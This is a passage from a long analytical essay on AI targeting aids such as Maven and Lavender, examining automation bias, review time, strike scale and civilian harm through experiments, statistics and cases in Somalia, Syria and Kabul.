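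Kahn and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. But someone whose answer matched the advice wasn't rejecting it. The finding about wrong advice is sounder, because a person who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has clearly been misled. Counting only the trials in which the AI and the participant disagreed would give a usable measure of both too much trust and too little, and the researchers presumably have the data to do this.

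### From ten decisions to hundreds

Even a well-measured experiment may not show how a targeting staff would behave in wartime. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the entire survey. They had little time to look at each aircraft, but they weren't tired or under fire, and their mistakes couldn't kill anyone. Lushenko likewise notes that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis.

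A short survey also can't reproduce how months of working with a mostly accurate system affect a person's attention. If software makes one wrong recommendation in 50, someone who sees ten has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing an error, so researchers have to make the advice wrong much more often to get any results. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day will see about one error a day, and may never find out which recommendation was wrong.

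Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improvements in software may therefore make reviewers less alert. Suppose one in ten recommendations is wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, so that 40 wrong targets get through in every 1,000 recommendations. If a better system is wrong only once in 50, but its less alert reviewers catch only 10 per cent of the errors, 18 get through. The better system is still safer per recommendation, but the number of wrong targets that get through falls by just over half, less than a buyer would expect from a four-fifths fall in the software's error rate.

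In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer with a ranked list of targets sees the software's answer first and may never form an independent one. People tend to defend a position they have already taken, so the experiment probably understates how often such an officer would go along with the software.

Pressure could make people trust a tool too much or too little. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often, though this was partly reasonable because they could see less of the aircraft. On the Vincennes, stress seems to have made the crew cling to their first interpretation. A person under stress may ignore a correct display if their first interpretation came from a colleague, or ignore evidence that the software is wrong if it came from the software.

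Responsibility also feels different when people can die. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people who defer to a machine feel less guilt because the machine, or the commanders who approved it, seem to share the blame. People deciding on an imaginary strike have little guilt to avoid, so they have less of this reason to defer. But real casualties could also make people more careful, and none of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

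The Israeli experiment seems hard to reconcile with intelligence officers' accounts, reported by Fortune (2024) among others, of reviews in Gaza that lasted only seconds. But both could be true, because a reviewer can distrust a system and still approve its recommendation if commanders want more targets and the rules don't require a second source. Kahn and colleagues argue that procedures may also require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior officers. A test of individuals alone at a screen would miss these institutional pressures, as well as what happened on the Vincennes, where crew members took one another's mistakes as evidence.

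Another gap is omission errors, in which people miss a problem because a system fails to warn them. In the aircraft experiments, participants could change their answers only after receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not test for these errors. Missing warnings are a serious danger in targeting, as at Minab, where nothing in the database entry indicated a school. Researchers could test for omission errors by giving staff a set of target folders, hiding a protected building in a few, and leaving the software's alert out of some of those.

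The experiments are good evidence that people do not always defer to software, and that training, stated reliability and the visible stakes can affect what they do. The experiments do not provide an error rate that a commander could apply to a targeting staff at war. Researchers could get closer to such a rate by testing whole teams during long exercises, with a system that is usually right, and recording every decision.

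### What improves reliance

After the Vincennes accident, most of the recommendations concerned the displays. The large screens could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time, so the captain and his main advisers had to look at a smaller display or listen to someone else. Crowe proposed showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and separating vital information from the rest. Crist wanted the Navy to study how stress affects crews and to include those effects in battle simulations. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

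These changes fit the causes the inquiry identified, particularly the one about altitude, since a word on a shared screen would have let several people notice that the spoken reports were wrong. A targeting aid could similarly show the evidence against a target next to its score, such as the age of the latest picture or an unexplained civilian entrance. This would still depend on the software having found that evidence.

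Explanations are a popular remedy, and the Israeli study gives them some support. The added detail reduced aversion and, according to the study, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But higher approval is an improvement only if people approve more good recommendations without also approving more bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to examine the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent written explanation may persuade reviewers without giving them anything to check, such as a link to the original photograph.

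Telling people how well a system has performed also seems to help. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Relying more on a better-tested adviser, whether human or AI, is sensible if the description is accurate. In this experiment, though, the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it more. A vendor's exaggerated claims could do the most damage among users who pay attention to them.

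The information also needs to be specific. A general warning that the software may be wrong can lead people to disregard the software altogether, as may have happened in the Australian simulations. Operators who are told that a model misses half of all vehicles in snow know to look again when there is snow, and can rely on the model in clear weather.

Training probably improves judgement, but the evidence is indirect. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants who had done badly when practising, and so had reason to doubt themselves, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This is more encouraging than a fall in switching, because it measures whether people changed the right answers. But nobody assigned these people to learn about AI, and those who had done so may have differed in other ways. Reliance also peaked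 among people with a middling background in AI, which suggests that a short introductory course could make some beginners overconfident. An army could check by testing the same people before and after the course.

Staff could also write down their own assessment before they see the software's, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This takes time, which they may not have when a launcher truck is about to leave. For a fixed building, an analyst could examine the pictures without seeing the score, and a disagreement with the software would prompt a second look. The analyst would also have to work without seeing the target folder's label, or the analyst and the software might both repeat an old mistake in it.

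To know whether any of these measures works, a force has to count the errors its reviewers catch. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons among the X-rays of real bags. A targeting staff could insert folders with known faults into the review queue, with a safeguard that removes them before anyone can order a strike. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 false targets in a year, *x* would be about 60 per cent. Adding 200 well-verified targets would show how many good ones they reject, which gives *y*. The results would show whether reviewers trust the software too much or too little, and commanders could compare results from the start and end of a shift.

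## How speed and scale affect human review and civilian harm

Even reviewers who trust the software as much as it deserves need time to examine each target, but armed forces buy targeting aids largely to save time. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, 20 people using the system can do the targeting work of 2,000. Probasco writes that the 20 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

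The corps did this in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets with no one living nearby. Probasco's team relied on interviews and one exercise it attended in June 2023. The claim is about efficiency and includes no error rate for either group.

It is also unclear who the 2,000 were. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, counts 1,966 people in the air operations centre on 21 March 2003. If Probasco's sources meant these people, the number includes staff who scheduled tankers and managed airspace, and only some of those counted worked on targets. The figure of 20 excludes the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped to develop the software. The corps also used Maven mainly for artillery and missiles, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe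 planning air strikes as significantly more complex.

Maven probably still cut staffing substantially, by nine-tenths if only 200 of the 2,000 people did comparable work. But matching the 2003 cell's pace is little evidence of accuracy. The Air Force counted 156 missions against urgent targets and 686 against other mobile or important ones, about 28 a day in total. Of the 156, 102 concerned weapons of mass destruction, and American inspectors later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of them. Another 50 targeted Iraqi leaders, and Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) concluded that none killed the intended person.

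The paper *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits Maven with helping US forces strike over 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. By the Air Force's count, though, the coalition struck almost 20,000 aim points in 30 days in 2003, or about 660 a day, without Maven. An aim point is the exact spot a weapon should hit, and an air base can have dozens, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But they do suggest that the size of the increase depends heavily on what people count.

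A gain in speed, whatever its exact size, can affect civilians. The force may attack more targets, reviewers may spend less time on each, and a smaller staff may include nobody who knows the area.

### More targets at the same error rate

Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Over a year, the system would produce 18,250 targets, about 180 times as many. If both have a 2 per cent error rate, the number of wrong targets rises from two a year to 365. Keeping that number at two would require an error rate of about one in 9,000.

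The error rate probably wouldn't stay the same. The 100 targets that analysts choose by hand are likely to be the ones they know best. If 5 per cent of the other 18,150 are wrong, the number of wrong targets rises to about 910 a year. Better software could also reduce the rate, but halving it to 1 per cent would still leave about 180 wrong targets a year.

These totals assume that the force strikes everything on the list. An air force that can carry out only 30 strikes a day can't carry out 50, even if the software finds 50 targets. Faster target production increases the number of strikes only when a shortage of targets was limiting them. Such shortages do occur. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets.

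### Less time for each target

The average time available for reviewing a target follows from simple division:

review time per target = (number of reviewers × hours each works) ÷ number of targets

The next table assumes that each reviewer spends a full eight-hour day on review. The middle column uses a real figure. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help pass 267 possible targets to Ukraine on its busiest day.

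| Reviewers | 50 targets a day | 267 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 20 | 3.2 hours | 36 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| 100 | 16 hours | 3 hours | 48 minutes |

If two people have to check each target independently, these times fall by half. Army leaders hope to work much faster than any of these rates. Probasco describes a goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, which would give a cell of 20 people 72 seconds for each. Some of those decisions would be to dismiss a target, which may take only a moment if it is obviously a tractor. Approving a building takes longer if the reviewer has to find out who is inside.

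One officer in Manson's book describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." How worrying this is depends on what the officer was accepting. A person can confirm in a second that an object marked in a photograph is a truck, but not that the truck belongs to the enemy or that attacking it would be lawful.

However, reviews can be short even when there are enough reviewers. The Israeli officer B. described spending 20 seconds on each target, and at that rate 60 targets take 20 minutes. He seems to have had time to look longer, though he may have had other duties and the targets may have arrived in bunches. If officers generally thought that junior militants weren't worth the time, as one of them told Abraham, more reviewers would have done little to lengthen the checks.

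Dividing reviewers' hours by the day's targets is also misleading for the first day of a war, because staffs prepare many targets long before it. Air Force Magazine (2003) reported that American forces spent months building dossiers on Iraqi targets before the 2003 invasion. If 20 reviewers have 100 working days to examine 1,000 targets, they can spend 16 hours on each, compared with 9.6 minutes if they have one day. So the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran don't imply hurried reviews.

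A target file prepared early can go out of date, as happened at Minab. Each prepared target therefore needs a second, shorter check just before the strike, and a staff that launches 1,000 strikes in a day has to do 1,000 checks at about the same time. Later in the war, as the prepared list runs out, more of the targets will be new, and reviewers will have only as much time to assess them as the daily pace of strikes allows. For launcher trucks and other moving targets, review time is limited in this way from the start.

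### Fewer people who might know the place

A large staff is slow and expensive, but it is more likely to include someone with local knowledge. Suppose one staff member in 100 knows a district well enough to recognise that a supposed barracks is now a clinic. A team of 20 has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a team of 200 has an 87 per cent chance.

A large staff is less of an advantage than it seems, because an analyst who knows the district can help only if that knowledge reaches the target folder, which did not happen at Minab. A small team with good software can see information that used to be scattered across many offices. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. In principle, the software could find the one analyst who knows the district and send them the folder, which may protect civilians better than 180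 extra people who never see it.

Cutting staff also makes a force less able to work without the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by the software may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements need, and that armed forces may then cope badly when the system fails. If a network failure forces 20 people to do by hand what once took 200, they can process only a tenth as many targets with the same care. The safe response would be to strike a tenth as many, but a commander in the middle of a campaign may not accept that.

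### How lawful strikes can add up

More targets can mean more civilian deaths even if every target is correctly identified and every strike is lawful. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, point out that the law of war forbids some attacks but doesn't oblige an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity to attack everything the law allowed. Targeting aids greatly increase that capacity, so destruction can move closer to the legal maximum.

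Suppose planners expect one civilian death for every ten strikes, and lawyers correctly judge that this isn't excessive for any of the targets. About ten civilians would die in a year with 100 strikes, and about 1,800 in a year with 18,250. Each strike passes the proportionality test, which applies to one attack at a time and sets no limit on total civilian deaths in the war.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and leaves open whether a bitter urban war would be much less destructive without the software. Armies have destroyed cities without any targeting aids. A force that can't find particular buildings may shell the whole district, in which case a longer list of specific targets could reduce the harm. Extra lawful strikes could also save lives by shortening a war, although the war with Iran offers little support for this.

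Shereshevsky and Shany's argument is most convincing for wars in which commanders want to hit as much as they lawfully can and lack only targets. Moral and practical restraint is already weak in such wars, and the staff's limited capacity may be the main limit on the number of strikes. A longer list of targets makes less difference where commanders are holding back by choice. One response they consider is stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that rely on decision-support software.

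### What commanders do with the time they save

People who favour these tools reply that staff can use the time they save to check targets better. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Suppose software cuts the time a staff spends gathering data for each target by 90 per cent, from nearly ten hours to about one. The staff could then prepare almost eight times as many targets with the same 18 minutes of analysis for each, or the same number as before with nine hours for each. It could also prepare five times as many with an hour of analysis for each, more than three times as long as before, so speed and care don't have to conflict.

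Cukor, who ran the project, gave rough percentages, but many analysts would recognise his complaint. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous, because users can compare all the sources on one screen and check the AI-applied labels. That is a good reason to think a careful staff could work faster and keep its standards, but it isn't evidence that staffs at war have done so.

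Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar point about planning ammunition deliveries, where staff could use the time saved either to react faster or to review plans for longer. But they warn of automation bias, and they expect the effect on civilians to depend largely on how well leaders oversee the tools.

Commanders have more reason to spend time checking targets when they have more candidates than they can strike. If an air force has 50 candidate targets but only enough bombs for 30 strikes a day, it can reject the 20 with the weakest evidence without reducing the number of strikes.

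Spare time alone isn't enough, though. Weeks of planning before the war with Iran didn't prevent the Minab strike. A rule can protect time for checking, as Israel's requirement for two human sources did before the army relaxed it. How a staff uses saved time also depends on what its superiors reward. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, judged the project by how much more efficient it made targeting, according to Probasco. That gave the developers freedom to experiment, but a staff judged the same way will tend to use saved time to produce more targets unless its superiors also count the errors.

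Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets and estimating civilian harm can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping the precautions the law requires. An article in War on the Rocks draws a related lesson from Gaza, that speed without understanding is not judgement. It also gives the usual reply, that the software only supports decisions and commanders remain accountable for them. But holding a commander accountable after a strike does little for the civilians it harmed if the commander had only a minute to decide.

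### Somalia before and after Maven

Most of these arguments rest on hypothetical numbers, because armed forces publish very little about the results of strikes that involved AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars that The Intercept also published, comes closest to a real comparison. Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017 in Somalia, where American special forces were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. The study compares the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The table takes the counts from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and adds the ratios.

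| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the higher number of deaths per strike.

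The average strike became deadlier because the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5. Strikes that harmed civilians killed two or three people on average in both periods. But only about nine strikes in the first period harmed civilians, so the rise could be due to chance.

The much bigger problem with blaming Maven is that the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without new software.

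The comparison is weaker still because the "before" period includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the nine months after Maven's arrival would keep the rules roughly constant, but the counts would be very small.

Maven also may not have affected strikes as soon as it arrived. Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot tell which ones Maven influenced.

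The death counts are also disputed. New America, a Washington research institute, counted 219 strikes and between six and 31 civilian deaths in Somalia during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Airwars' own publications give different lower bounds. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair. Shabibi's minimum for four of those years is 104, which suggests that the study included a wider set of allegations. If Airwars applied the same standard before and after December 2017, the ratios could still be roughly right even if the totals are too high or too low.

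The data support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. They also don't show that Maven failed to reduce it, because the looser rules could hide a benefit. If those rules alone would have doubled the deaths per strike, a rise by a factor of only 1.3 would be evidence that Maven helped. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's main software contractor, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The military could test this claim by recording which strikes used Maven and comparing them with strikes of the same kind that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules.

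### The vehicle near Barisha

Maven reportedly played a part in an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most US surveillance equipment was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

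Shabibi connects this detection with the attack on a 35-year-old man named Barakat, who was on his way home with two friends after working at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm, and his left hand is partly disabled. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

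If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then had to decide whether the people inside were a threat, and the detection did little to help with that decision. A test that counted correct detections would record this case as a success.

Algorithmic detection can also protect soldiers. Kraus describes another raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. If the vehicle at Barisha had carried gunmen, detecting it might have saved American lives. But each extra detection gives the commander of a raid another decision to make, and the published accounts don't establish how long the commander at Barisha had to decide or what other information was available.

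Faster detection might also have prevented a mistaken American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Maven was not used in the strike, and a member of the Maven team later claimed that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Software might have spotted children near the car, but an alert would have saved the civilians only if it had reached the crew before they fired and the crew had then waited to find out who was there.

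## The argument for restricting targeting aids, premise by premise

Critics of targeting aids seldom set out their whole case at once, but most of it fits into five steps:

1. War contains uncertainty that no model removes.
2. Targeting aids are reliable only under conditions that often don't hold in war.
3. Human review doesn't dependably catch the tools' errors.
4. Targeting with the tools therefore does more harm than targeting without them.
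5. Governments should therefore restrict their use.

The difficult step is showing that targeting aids cause more wrongful deaths than targeting without them. If war is uncertain, the aids are unreliable and reviewers miss errors, then the aids will cause some wrongful deaths, but people working without them might cause just as many. The argument is strongest when it includes the number of strikes, because an aid that leaves each strike as dangerous as before will still cause more deaths if it leads to many more strikes.

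### Uncertainty and unreliable conditions

Watts and Beyerchen use military history to defend the claim about uncertainty, and Renic uses ethics. Even people who want more AI in targeting accept the claim. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the American research organisation CNA, argues that software can protect civilians but that no technology can reduce the risk to zero. A warehouse may have become a religious centre since the data was last updated, a hospital's painted symbol may have weathered, and people may walk into the target area just before the order to attack.

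Analysts without software face the same uncertainty. Suppose 10 of every 100 strikes hit the wrong target, and nobody could have foreseen 4 of those 10. A better method could cut the errors to 4 and a worse one could increase them, but no method could eliminate those 4. So someone can agree with Clausewitz about the uncertainty of war and still support or oppose restricting the software.

The claim about conditions is stronger. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that automation is risky where data are sparse, and Maven's rate of correct identifications once fell by half in snow. One response is to use a tool only in conditions where it has passed tests. This works for weather, which anyone can see, but works badly for changes that a staff may not notice, such as an evacuation that makes displaced families look like fugitives in the phone data. Tools that infer who belongs to an armed group therefore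 need tighter limits than tools that recognise trucks.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of the machine creates "a false sense of security". Branka Marijan, a Canadian arms-control researcher, fears that human review will become a formality as software speeds up targeting. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan adds that a system influences the decision long before anyone approves a strike, because it affects what commanders see and which options look credible.

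*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a flight-simulator experiment from 1992. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

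The Israeli experiments with military personnel found no automation bias, so reviewers don't always defer to the software. In Wood and Rebera's description of how review should work, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, the user sees no weapon in the video, and nothing further happens. But this depends on the user having both the time and the evidence to check. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the officers using Lavender had no time to check its output, their errors were wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. Commanders would then bear more of the blame, but the wrong targets would still pass review.

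Even if people review a tool's advice poorly, the tool doesn't necessarily do more harm than good. The flight-simulator figures cover only cases where the automated checklist was wrong. Suppose correct advice would cut the pilots' error rate from 25 to 5 per cent. The checklist would then reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 29 per cent of emergencies, even though most pilots followed it when it was wrong.

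Kahn wants armed forces to manage over-reliance on automation through training, testing and doctrine, rather than avoid automation. US Navy pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18, because the computer handles the take-off more safely than they do. Kahn's advice is reasonable, but a targeting officer may never find out whether the computer was right, whereas a Navy pilot finds out within seconds.

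### Ten deaths in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. The case shows that people can make grave mistakes without a targeting aid.

Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans in a bomb attack at Kabul airport. In the 36 hours before the drone strike, commanders received more than 60 intelligence reports of further attacks, many mentioning a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, gave these details in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

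As many as six drones were watching a compound that the staff linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The staff followed it for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He received a bag, picked up passengers, stopped twice at the organisation's office and loaded containers into the boot. The staff thought the containers held explosives, but they apparently held water for his home. At 4:51 p.m. he backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later a missile hit the car. The staff thought the large fireball came from exploding bombs, but a propane tank was the more likely cause.

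The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. It found no violation of law. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, thought the intelligence was probably sound but that the staff had wrongly linked it to this house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. The bag looked suspicious because the airport bombing had involved a computer bag. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan.

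Hypothetical numbers can show how much difference the bias makes. Suppose one in ten cars that visit the compound is part of an attack. Each new fact about a car then changes the probability that it is part of an attack, according to how much more likely that fact is for an attacker than for an ordinary visitor.

| Evidence, in order | Times likelier for an attacker | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
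| Visit to the compound | – | 10 per cent |
| White Corolla | 3 | 25 per cent |
| Bag changes hands | 2 | 40 per cent |
| Containers in the boot | 2 | 57 per cent |
| Long stops at an aid office | 1/5 | 21 per cent |

A staff that treats each of the three suspicious facts as ten times more likely for an attacker will put the probability of an attacker at 99 per cent. Learning about the aid office would then lower it only to 96 per cent, so it would hardly have mattered to people who were already convinced.

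### Whether software would have helped

Lewis and Ilachinski examined this case and suggested several uses of AI. Software that detects people could have warned the staff about civilians near the car. An automatic pause could then have given them time to look again. Software could also have helped them learn what ordinary civilian life in the area looked like, including where aid workers go.

The warning could have come in time, but only just. According to CBS News, investigators found a previously unnoticed child in footage from two minutes before the launch. Just Security reported that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch. Larry Lewis, the CNA study's co-author, wrote in Just Security's *Hidden Negligence* that the children were apparently outside the frame. Software can't detect people outside the frame. Forces in Afghanistan had already found that zooming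 out just before firing was a simpler remedy.

A warning also has to reach the person who can stop the strike. CIA staff reportedly saw the children but couldn't alert the drone operators in time, and support teams could reach the strike cell only through a chat system. An alert that appeared on another team's screen would probably also have reached the operators too late.

Even with a perfect warning, the staff would still have believed that Ahmadi was a bomber, and they might have waited for the children to leave and then killed him. Knowing that he had spent hours at an aid office would have addressed the original mistake. Lewis writes that the military's systems for avoiding strikes on humanitarian sites should have contained the office's address. Looking it up requires little AI, but it does require a database and someone who thinks to search it.

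Software could also have made things worse. A tool that scores vehicles by their stops and contacts might have rated the Corolla highly for the same bad reasons the staff did, and they could have taken the score as independent confirmation. They already assumed that a man who approached the car in the courtyard was an accomplice, and a score based on association would have rested on the same assumption.

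A better use would have been to count how many other cars in Kabul followed a similar pattern over a day. Realistic figures for how common white Corollas, bags and containers were would have weakened each clue. Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that the official review recommended the simpler step of giving someone in the strike team the job of questioning its conclusions. A language model could help that person by listing innocent explanations, though a frightened team might ignore both the person and the list.

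A tool for finding civilians would probably have helped somewhat, while a tool for scoring threats could easily have made things worse, so a general verdict on "AI targeting" would obscure the difference between them.

### What the tools should be compared with

One famous mistake can't show how often people err without aids, but the wider record is also poor. Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained 1,311 confidential military assessments of alleged civilian harm from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. In reporting reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, Khan describes staff who mistook men on motorcycles for attackers and a child for an "unknown heavy object". The military found 216 of the allegations credible. In more than half of those cases, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon was launched and were killed.

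Lewis has analysed about 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of those in Afghanistan. McKenzie and another senior commander denied systemic problems, but Lewis told PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that the same patterns recurred in thousands of strikes. His findings are the best objection to the claim that targeting aids do more harm, because staff working without a flawed aid may also make serious mistakes.

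Critics reply that the tools also increase the number of strikes. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* argues that the tools make killing possible at scale, despite their sellers' promises of precision. It notes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran, more than in the first six months of the bombing of Islamic State. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) also links AI targeting to increasing civilian harm.

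Both sides can be right, because they compare the tools with different alternatives. In this imaginary case, a tool halves the deaths per strike:

| | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Without it, same number of strikes | 250 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Without it, at the slower pace | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |

Judging whether the tool saves lives requires a forecast of what commanders would have done without it, which is harder to test than a classifier. An advocate who assumes the strikes would have happened anyway will credit the tool with saving 50 lives, while a critic who assumes the force would have struck less often will blame it for ten deaths. If the force would otherwise have shelled the whole district, the tool could be credited with saving even more lives.

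Past experience gives the critics some support. Lewis told Khan that American forces acquired precise weapons and then attacked in places they would previously have avoided, instead of using the weapons to "buy down risk for civilians". Better cameras did not guarantee safety either. Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to harm civilians than strikes by crewed aircraft, largely because essential information didn't reach the person approving the strike.

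### Evidence for a fair comparison

Albergotti suggests judging military AI the way people should judge self-driving cars, by overall safety rather than single accidents. Uber closed its self-driving programme after one accident, although Albergotti thinks such cars drive more cautiously than people and have far fewer fatal crashes. The principle is sound, but researchers have mileage records and police crash reports for cars and nothing similar for targeting aids.

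The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American air strike in Iraq in February 2024, illustrates the problem. US forces attacked more than 85 targets that night, and an official said at the time that Maven had helped to identify targets. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, the military first replied that there was no sign of AI at any point in the targeting process, and then that it had no way of knowing. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of official assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used in choosing the target.

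Better records would let researchers compare similar strikes with and without a tool, but every site would also have to be investigated equally thoroughly, by people who don't know whether the staff used the tool. In Khan's documents, military investigators had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, so existing counts would miss many deaths. Researchers would also need the total number of strikes and the targets that each staff rejected, since a tool can do good by preventing a strike.

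Researchers would need data on many strikes to show that a tool reduces civilian harm. Suppose a tool cuts the share of strikes that harm civilians from 15 to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 700 strikes with the tool and 700 without. The published figures for Somalia cover 217 strikes in total.

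Researchers could test the software on past strikes, which would cost less than a field trial and put nobody at risk. They could take the original footage and intelligence from past cases, including Kabul and the 216 credible cases, and mix in strikes that harmed no civilians. They could then measure how often the software raised an alarm before launch, and how often it raised a false one. The test wouldn't show whether crews under fire would heed the alarm, but if the alarm usually came too late, researchers could reject the software without a field trial.

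Governments would have to release the evidence, at least to cleared researchers. The Pentagon published a one-page summary of the Kabul investigation but kept the report classified, as Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* noted. More than a year later, the New York Times released a redacted military report. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), it showed that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the day after the strike, although it didn't officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September.

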